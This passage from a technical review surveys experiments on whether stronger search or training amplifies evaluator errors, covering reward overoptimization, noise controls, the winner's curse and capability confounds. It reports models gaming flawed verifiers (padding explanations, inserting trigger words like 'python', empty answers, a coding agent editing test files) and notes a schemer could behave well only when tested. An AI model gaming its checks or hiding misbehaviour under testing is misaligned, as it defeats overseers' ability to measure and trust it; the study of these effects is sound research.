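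Researchers should therefore compare the evaluator with the reference on base outputs before the sweep, separately at each level of proxy score. High overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement about failures. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), two graders agree on 90 of 100 outputs, passing 85 and failing 5. Given their pass rates, they would agree on 82 by chance alone. They agree on only 5 of the 15 outputs that at least one of them failed.

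The comparison cannot cover scores higher than any in the base sample, so it is worth repeating during the search. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning version in which the researchers measured, every 50 steps, how often the proxy and gold models ranked pairs of the policy's current answers in the same order.

### What a second evaluator cannot detect

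Two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. In the tasks where the classifiers agreed, the searches still produced molecules that no chemist would want, including some with long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

Kajino and colleagues separate two sources of error. *Misspecification* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the type of predictor can't represent the true property. The other error comes from using the same limited data both to guide the search and to score the results. Two predictors of the same type, trained on different halves of one dataset, have the same misspecification, so comparing them can reveal only the error from limited data.

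Misspecification can inflate estimated performance more than limited data does. Kajino and colleagues measured both effects in a simulated task where they knew the "true" property because they had defined it with another predictor. With 128 training molecules, the inflation from misspecification was about twice as large.

A held-out predictor also measures the limited-data error badly. Researchers train it on the held-out data, so it has its own error, whereas in ordinary machine learning they only use held-out data to calculate an average. Kajino and colleagues proved that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ training examples, no faster than the error being measured. They recommend the *bootstrap*, which repeats the whole procedure on random resamples of the data and whose bias shrinks as $1/N^2$.

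### The limits of gold models

A gold model avoids these problems because its scores count as the truth within the experiment. But Gao and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the results apply to people.

The gold and proxy reward models all used the GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may be correlated. Similar networks may overrate the same strange answers, even when people would not, and the gold score would then fall later than human ratings do. The gold model may also underrate a strange answer that the proxy rates correctly, in which case the gold score falls although quality has not.

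Experiments differ in how well they guard against shared errors. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the gold model and the proxies learned from the same collection of preferences, Unified-Feedback, so the experiment would miss any error they both learned from it.

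Scoring the same outputs with two unrelated gold models would be a better check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses two gold models, Skywork-8B and GPT-4.1 Nano, but to score different policies, so we can't tell from its results whether both scores would have declined in the same run.

The other doubt is whether a gold model reflects what people want. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched human preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs. People often disagree with each other about as much, so that may be close to the best possible. But we can't tell from this figure whether the mismatches are random or systematic, or how well the model matches human preferences on answers produced by strong search.

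### Sweeps with human ratings

According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, nearly all earlier work on reward overoptimization relied on synthetic references. The paper's more realistic test still used a model, GPT-4o, rather than people to compare checkpoints.

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used existing collections of texts, mainly summaries and translations, that several people had rated. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other people's ratings as the reference. The researchers increased pressure by tilting, which only changes the weight of each text, so they could use the same ratings at every pressure.

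For a small KL divergence $d$, they showed that the gain in the reference score is approximately

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat{r})}{\sigma_{\hat{r}}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reference score, $\hat{r}$ is the proxy score and $\sigma_{\hat{r}}$ is the proxy's standard deviation. If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, the first term predicts a gain of about 0.22 at 0.10 nats. A negative $B$ means the gain is starting to level off. Estimates of $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the texts predicted the curve for the other 70% better than estimates of $A$ alone did.

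Choi and colleagues went no further than 0.10 nats, though, which is less than the shift of about 0.19 nats from picking the better of two draws. Their experiment is good evidence that a human reference is practical under gentle pressure, but it doesn't test whether human ratings eventually fall as pressure increases. With much stronger tilting, a few texts would carry nearly all the weight, so the result would depend on a handful of ratings.

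### Sweeps with checkable answers

Problems with a known answer allow much stronger pressure. Yano and colleagues tested their theory of best-of-n on real reward-model scores for such problems, and the results were consistent with it. They also propose a stopping rule that doesn't use the answer key, so the key can still serve as an independent reference. The rule fits two normal distributions to the reward model's scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents right answers, and estimates when wrong answers will start to get the highest score.

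*AgentV-RL* (2026) gives best-of-n accuracy on maths problems with three language models as judges. These are the results, in percent, on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Judge | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.7 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |

With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so there is no clear trend. The range is also narrow, from about 2.5 to 3.9 nats, and the curves could change direction below or above it.

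Even an automatic check can become unreliable under pressure. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one in a thousand wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) confirms the pattern by having human experts recheck answers that a verifier had accepted. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts needed to get an answer accepted, and language-model judges underestimated that share. Rechecking a random sample of outputs produced under the highest pressure is therefore worthwhile even when the reference looks exact.

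## Ruling out capability gains

Changes in a system's capability can make the evidence for amplification look stronger or weaker than it is. Extra search usually makes a system better at both the real task and exploiting the evaluator. For example, a coding agent with more attempts may fix more bugs and also find more ways to pass tests without fixing anything. If the fixes outweigh the exploits, the reference score rises and hides the growing harm from the evaluator's errors.

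New abilities can also look like amplification. Suppose a large version of the agent can work out how to edit the test files and a small version can't. Both search equally hard for a high score on the same tests, but only the large one cheats. A researcher who compares them will see the reference score fall, even though the optimization pressure was the same.

Some designs avoid part of this problem. Karwowski and colleagues computed each policy directly, so their agents did not become more skilled as pressure rose. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned world model with a simulator, which removed one difference in ability, the accuracy of predictions. Most experiments need a comparison run instead.

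### Measuring the shortfall

To find out how much the evaluator's errors lower the reference score, researchers need to know how well the same search would have done without those errors. They can measure this with the reference arm, in which the same search selects on the trusted reference. The *shortfall* is the reference score in this arm minus the reference score in the ordinary run.

These invented figures show why the comparison matters.

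| Search selects on | Reference score, low pressure | Reference score, high pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Trusted reference | 0.52 | 0.80 | +0.28 |
| Shortfall | 0.02 | 0.25 | +0.23 |

There is no turning point here. The first row alone shows that harder search helps, but not that the same extra search could have achieved more than five times the gain with an accurate objective.

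The 0.23 in the corner is a *difference-in-differences*, a standard measure in economics for comparing how two groups change. If $J_E(p)$ and $J_R(p)$ are the reference scores at pressure $p$ when the search selects on the evaluator and on the reference, then

$$\Delta = \left[J_R(p_2) - J_R(p_1)\right] - \left[J_E(p_2) - J_E(p_1)\right].$$

The subtraction removes any general improvement that adds the same amount to both scores. It relies on three assumptions.

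- With an accurate evaluator, the extra search would have helped both runs equally. This can fail if one score is easier to learn from than the other.
- A difference of 0.1 means the same everywhere on the scale. If the reference arm is already close to the maximum score, the shortfall has little room to grow.
- The reference stays accurate even when the search optimizes it.

Independent noise also makes the shortfall grow. In the earlier example of a noisy but harmless evaluator, the shortfall grows from 0.16 with 10 draws to 0.34 with 1,000. A growing shortfall does not by itself establish amplification, so the experiment also needs a noise-matched arm.

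A ratio can be more informative than a difference. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines *oracle-gap recovery* as the share of the gain from perfect selection that the actual selector achieves. In the example above, the noisy evaluator recovers about 89% of the gain however many draws it gets. The evaluator with the rare defect recovers 87% with 10 draws, 73% with 100 and −6% with 1,000. The constant 89% depends on quality and noise both being normally distributed, so a falling ratio doesn't always indicate a systematic error.

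### A plateau in repeated sampling

For problems with checkable answers, perfect selection succeeds whenever at least one sample is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compares this ceiling with the results of practical selection methods. When a reward model chose the answer, the success rate stopped improving at around 100 samples, but the ceiling kept rising until nearly every problem had at least one correct sample.

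The invented table shows this pattern, with a growing shortfall and no turning point. But majority voting, which picks the most common answer, also levelled off at around 100 samples, so a plateau can occur without a flawed reward model.

Perfect selection is also a very demanding standard on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of containing a right answer. When they do, a selector usually has to pick it out from about 99 wrong ones, and even a good evaluator with a little noise would often fail.

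### Training on an exact reward

Reinforcement learning needs a separate training run for the reference arm, and few tasks have a reference that is safe to train on. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that has one. A language model has to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the situation that mattered. The ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, give only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

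The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this exact reward, and trained copies of it on flawed verifiers. All the models started with a true score of 0.73 on rules held out of training. Each row of the table is an average of two runs, except the last, which is a single run.

| Verifier used in training | Final true score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.87 | None |
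| No penalty for citing irrelevant features | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Misreads each feature's status 15% of the time | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Training against the verifier with no penalty for irrelevant features led the model to pad its explanations. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while the models trained on the exact reward ended at about four. About 0.14 of the 0.22 shortfall was improvement that the model missed, and 0.08 was a decline from its starting score. The model improves under the same training with an exact reward, so general damage from training is unlikely to explain the decline.

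Random misreadings produced almost the same shortfall without padding. So even with a perfect reference, the size of the shortfall doesn't show whether a model has exploited a systematic error.

The last row shows how the first assumption can fail. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and received full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. The number of steps was the same as in the reference arm, but the optimization pressure was much lower.

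Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison for the padding verifier ten times with different software, models and settings. The shortfall was positive every time, but only 0.017 to 0.096. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it.

One of these tests deliberately changed capability. More initial training on example explanations raised the starting score of the model Phi-3.5-mini from 0.672 to 0.764, and the shortfall then rose from 0.017 to 0.087. The reinforcement learning was otherwise the same, so a researcher unaware of the extra training might have attributed the larger shortfall to stronger optimization. However, the 0.087 figure has a standard error of about 0.03, and a better-trained version of another model, Qwen3-4B, showed no such increase. Doubling Phi's reinforcement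 learning steps made no detectable difference either.

### Agents with more abilities

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid.

They define *optimization power* as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. This includes the agent's capabilities, so it is broader than optimization pressure.

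| What changed | Capability or pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Mainly capability | True reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards |
| Precision of actions | Capability | In traffic, true reward fell while the flawed reward stayed about the same |
| Quality of observations | Capability | In the COVID setting, true reward fell slightly while the flawed reward stayed about the same |
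| Training steps | Both | In Riverraid, true reward rose and then fell |

In four of the five cases where larger models did worse, the drop was sudden. One of these four cases involved cars merging onto a highway. The true reward depended on commute times, but the flawed reward used average speed instead. Small models let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger models stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck on the ramp.

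Stopping a car requires no special skill, so the small models may have been capable of this policy but failed to find it. Wahi makes this distinction between the policies a system can represent and those its optimizer finds. If larger networks are better at finding high-scoring policies, model size changes the effective optimization pressure as well as capability.

In the COVID setting, new ability is a more natural explanation. The flawed reward ignored political cost, and larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before the outbreak was visible in hospitals. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but early restrictions could be unpopular. The larger models were better at the task they were given, and the way they achieved this also raised the political cost.

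Greater capability can also raise the true reward under a flawed objective. In Riverraid, one flawed objective rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points too.

The study has no reference arm trained on the true reward. If larger models in such an arm had improved while those trained on the flawed reward got worse, we could rule out that larger networks were simply harder to train. Even then, the comparison would not show whether the harm came from new abilities or from stronger optimization.

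### Later tests in the same settings

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on both rewards in three of these settings and in a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the flawed reward also increases when it stands in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

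| Setting | Base policy | Trained on flawed reward | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every setting, training on the flawed reward made the agent worse than the base policy, and training on the true reward made it better. Reinforcement learning was therefore not harmful in itself. (The insulin result is not a repeat of the earlier one. Pan and his co-authors treated the patient's health risk as the flawed reward and cost as the true one, and the later study reversed these roles.)

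Laidlaw and colleagues also varied pressure more directly by penalizing agents for departing from the base policy. With the best penalty, the traffic agent trained on the flawed reward scored −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy. Without a penalty, it scored −57,380. The agent's network and abilities were the same in both cases, so this is better evidence about pressure than a comparison of model sizes. However, choosing the best penalty required the true reward.

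A reference arm's score is not always an upper bound, because reinforcement learning can fail to find the best policy even with a perfect objective. In the grid world, an agent trained on the flawed reward with a penalty scored 9.17, while one trained on the true reward scored 8.54. The researchers also tested language models, using a larger reward model as the true reward. They did not train on that reward because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too, so a reference arm would have violated the third assumption.

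### Larger language models

Gao and colleagues tested capability separately by training policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Gao and colleagues expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Repeating the test with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

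This suggests that a more capable policy does not necessarily exploit a reward model more. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a larger policy is better at imitating the human demonstrations it learned from before reinforcement learning. The experiment compared only two sizes, a fivefold range, so it can't rule out a gradual trend or a sudden change at a larger size. In the traffic study and its companion settings, model size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

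A later study of larger language models, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), trained policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on maths, coding and science questions shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. This agrees with the finding that larger policies benefit less, but it doesn't show that they exploit the reward model more. A stronger policy has fewer mistakes left to correct, and the study doesn't compare turning points across policy sizes.

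To separate the effect of optimization pressure from that of capability, researchers would need to sweep pressure at several model sizes, with a reference arm at each. If the shortfall grew with pressure at every size, greater capability alone could not explain it. If it grew only with model size, capability would be the more likely cause.

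## Ruling out accumulated noise

Random error can make a system with the right objective look as if it is pursuing a wrong one. Three kinds of noise can have this effect, and each needs its own control.

| Noise | How it imitates a wrong objective | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky evaluator errors | The winner's proxy score rises faster than its quality | Noise-matched arm |
| Variation between runs | One run ends badly by chance | Repeated runs, to see whether failures agree in direction |
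| Small mistakes in a long sequence | Longer plans fail more often | Varying search width at a fixed length |

### The winner's curse

Selecting on a noisy score makes the winner look better than it is, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes how it affects choices between medical treatments, policies and machine-learning models.

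Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. If the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of $s$ and each measurement has independent noise of size $e$, the best of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by

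$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four. With invented values of 3 points for $s$ and 9 for $e$, the winner is overrated by about 8.8 points. Sixteen times as many questions would cut $e$ to 2.25 and the overrating to about 1.4.

In the preregistered runs, the final version's score on the selection questions exceeded its accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

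The winner's curse normally inflates the proxy score without lowering the reference score. But in a loop that keeps editing its own last version, noise can also lower the reference score. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, and noise makes the best of them look like an improvement in half of the rounds. The system then loses 1 point per round on average while recording only gains. This is plausible because after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites actually improved on the current version. However, the decline Hu and Tang saw in exploratory runs did not recur in the preregistered ones.

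Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A trusted reference also prevents this bias on average, provided it isn't used for selection.

### The noise-matched arm

Held-out scores show how much the evaluator overrated the winners, but not whether random error would have led to as much overrating. A *noise-matched arm* tests this by running the same search on the reference score plus random noise as large as the frozen evaluator's error on base outputs. Researchers measure that error before the sweep, with the evaluator and reference scores on a common scale. They should draw the noise once for each output and reuse it, because a frozen evaluator also gives the same output the same score every time.

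The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Consider the defective evaluator from the earlier worked example, which overrates one bad output in a thousand by 8 points. One version of the arm adds normal noise with the same variance as the evaluator's error. Another shuffles the evaluator's actual errors among the outputs, so that one random output in a thousand gets the extra 8 points. These are the true quality scores of the selected outputs.

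| Draws | Defective evaluator | Reference plus normal noise | Reference plus shuffled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 2.19 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | −0.20 | 2.83 | 1.24 |

The shuffled errors cause a fall, unlike normal noise. Very large errors can therefore cause a fall even when they are unrelated to quality, because a search that finds one returns an essentially random output. The remaining difference at 1,000 draws, from 1.24 to −0.20, arises because the real evaluator's large errors fall on bad outputs. An experiment that tested only normal noise would wrongly attribute the whole fall to this link between large errors and bad outputs.

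Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact answer checker with one kind of error added at a time. The unaltered checker was the trusted reference.

| Error added to the checker | True score over training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers, or accepts wrong ones, at random (20% or 50%) | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
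| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound reasoning. When it used "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the result, so training rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers.

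The size of the initial error predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. This is good evidence that errors a model can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones. However, Egashira and colleagues designed the errors by hand and did not match the random and systematic errors in size.

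Random errors are not always harmless in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a simple formula for their effect. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Flipping 40% of all rewards leaves a $J$ of 0.2, which should slow learning without stopping it. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test with noise on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4. Researchers therefore need to run the noise-matched arm on their own model rather than rely on the formula.

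### Fresh noise and fixed errors

Averaging repeated evaluations reduces only noise that changes each time. Suppose a language-model judge adds half a point to any padded answer, and its scores also vary randomly between calls with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 calls cuts that standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the half point unchanged. The search may then select padded answers more reliably, because less noise hides the bonus.

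A quick test is to score the winners again with the same evaluator. Any average drop comes from noise that changes with each scoring, and any remaining overrating is a fixed error. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score has no such noise at this stage, so all of its overrating will remain.

Averaging over different evaluators does not remove the errors they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

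Held-out data don't remove misspecification either, as in the molecule searches. In an extreme case from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a straight-line model predicts the outcomes of past treatments very accurately but recommends the most extreme treatment, whose true outcome is zero. A winner's curse that remains after the data are split is therefore evidence of a systematic error.

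### Repeated runs

Training runs with identical settings can end differently because the random seed affects which outputs the model tries. If final reference scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 5-point drop in one run is within normal variation. An average drop of 5 points over ten runs would be more than three standard errors.

Averaging across runs can also hide collapses in individual runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a model was trained on maths problems against a language-model judge. Five of ten runs collapsed, so a researcher with a single run would have had an even chance of missing the problem. In most of the collapsed runs, the model learned the same exploit, which was to give an empty answer. We would expect random failures to differ from run to run.

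*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) provides a stricter check by predicting the direction of failure before training. In six runs, the model could exploit either of two patterns that a judge wrongly accepted, each present in 3% to 3.8% of its initial answers. A measure computed before training correctly predicted which pattern would win in all six runs, while guessing would get all six right one time in 64.

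Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the objective is at fault, because anything else the runs share could also make them agree. For example, the 256-token limit in the experiment by Sahoo and Shenk would have cut off long answers in every run. The reference arm is still needed to rule out such causes.

### Mistakes that compound

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, even with a perfect objective. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps at which success falls to a level $s$, if each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and no mistake is ever corrected:

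$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% reliability, and after about 693 at 99.9%.

A larger search budget often comes with longer plans or reasoning, where mistakes can compound. To separate the effects of search and length, researchers can vary the number of candidates at a fixed length, then vary the length with a fixed number of candidates. If the reference score falls only as sequences get longer, compounding mistakes are a likely cause. If it falls as the number of candidates grows at a fixed length, compounding alone can't explain the drop, although a planner may still be exploiting errors in its world model. Search width can also affect length, as it did in machine translation, so researchers may have to force every output to the same length.

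A decline steeper than $p^t$ is not necessarily a sign of a wrong objective. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all of the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half of its sequences correctly by the 15th turn.

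Accuracy on individual steps also fell over time. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no errors. They did worse still when it contained more errors, so past mistakes made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so the right baseline depends on the type of model.

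### Bias and variance in a fixed model

We can also ask a single trained model the same question many times and see whether its errors agree. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They were testing a proposal from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023) that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

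They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. The variation here comes from randomly sampling a fixed model's answers and, on some tasks, from changing the worked examples in the prompt, whereas statisticians usually measure variance by retraining a model several times. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes mostly cancel out.

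For example, suppose a model writes a program 30 times and a certain test passes 24 times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8. The squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the total error is 0.20. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question, which was enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark but not for individual questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on four kinds of task:

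- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- programming problems from SWE-bench, scored with unit tests
- questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected
- a simulated optimization task, using small models that the researchers trained themselves.

### Longer reasoning, larger budgets and averaging

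Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, or the number of actions, on every kind of task. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers was substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but length may still not be the cause. A question may allow more plausible wrong answers at the end of a long argument than a short one.

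By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that larger budgets help models correct their own mistakes. How long a model happens to reason is therefore a different variable from how long it is allowed to reason, and the experimenter controls only the second.

Averaging also reduced incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, while bias stayed the same. As with an evaluator's scores, averaging a model's answers reduced fresh noise but not fixed error.

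Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, and that trend was noisy.

### The simulated optimizer

For the optimization task, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function. They then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose over the steps, and increasing model size reduced bias much more than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

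One problem with this interpretation is that the models always chose their most probable output, so they would make exactly the same error whenever they began from the same starting point. "Variance" here means differences between starting points, and some of it may be systematic error that depends on where the model starts.

### What this implies for amplification

A falling share of bias is compatible with bias that grows in absolute terms, as in this invented example.

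| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Bias as a share of error | 50% | 25% |

The squared bias doubles while its share of the total error halves. Similarly, in the real data on GPQA, both bias and variance rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster. The result therefore shows only that inconsistent errors grow faster than systematic ones, not that systematic errors shrink.

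The study also didn't test the amplification hypothesis directly. It had no frozen evaluator for a search to exploit, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for their tasks. They worry that when an objective is wrong, the part of the bias that comes from it would come to dominate as models improve.

Their measure could still be useful in a direct test. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one answer in a thousand contains an overrated trick, and that each such answer counts as an error. With a single draw, errors are rare and inconsistent, and variance makes up 99.9% of the total error. With best-of-1,000, the trick appears in 63% of selected answers, and variance's share falls to 37%. With best-of-10,000, almost every selected answer contains the trick, and almost all of the error is bias. If selection makes rare errors consistent in this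 way, error-incoherence should fall as pressure increases at a fixed length, whereas it rises with longer reasoning.

### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects to calling variance's share of error "incoherence", because by this measure a highly capable model with tiny errors could be very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. He also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. For example, larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. He attributes the small models' bias in the simulated task to a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue the wrong goal.

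One reply on the researchers' behalf agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologized for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He considers the effect of task length extremely robust and the effect of model size complex. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

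RobertM also says that the paper assumes away AI systems that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would consistently achieve an unwanted outcome and so would show up as bias. That is true only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test, because one that behaved well whenever it was tested would show no bias.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes separating errors by cause. A model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post suggests repeating the key information just before the decision, then letting the model ask for more. Only failures that persist after both steps would point to wrong values. The post predicts that few will, but reports no experiment. The first step would be useful in any sweep over length,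 because an agent that has forgotten its instructions can behave exactly like one with a different goal.

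## Ruling out distribution shift caused by the search

The noise in a noise-matched arm is the same size as the evaluator's error on base outputs. That size may be wrong for the outputs of a strong search, which can differ from anything in the evaluator's training data. This change in inputs, called *distribution shift*, can make the evaluator less accurate.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early test in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for Atari games and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model rose while its game score plummeted. Amplification could explain this, but so could distribution shift, since the new agent could reach situations missing from the reward model's training data, where the model's scores may have been little better than guesses.

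### Two readings of the same decline

On one interpretation, distribution shift is a confound, because an evaluator can learn the right goal for familiar outputs and still score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. A fall in the reference score would then reflect a lack of data on unfamiliar outputs, and researchers should remove the shift before drawing conclusions about the objective.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument precise. If a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, training it on base outputs gives the best fit for those outputs, which is generally not the best fit for the outputs of a trained policy. This mismatch remains even with unlimited labels on base outputs.

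On the other reading, distribution shift is how search amplifies error, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law and the survey by Wang and colleagues. If search causes errors by moving outputs into regions where the evaluator is wrong, an experiment that prevents the shift also prevents the effect it was meant to measure.

Researchers should leave the distribution shift in if they want to know whether harder search on a given evaluator makes results worse, because a developer who uses that evaluator will get the worse results whatever their cause. If they want to know whether the evaluator has learned a wrong goal, they need to separate the errors it makes on familiar outputs from those that appear only on unfamiliar ones. The remedy also depends on the cause, since more labels on unusual outputs could make up for missing data but wouldn't correct a mistake that comes from the labels themselves.

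Harm can occur even when the outputs are familiar. Wahi points out that an evaluator can have a large error near the base policy, as in the earlier example where the overrated output made up half of all draws.

### Coverage

How much does accuracy on base outputs guarantee about the results of a search? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer in terms of *coverage*, which measures how well the base policy represents a better policy $\pi^*$ that the search is trying to match:

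$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

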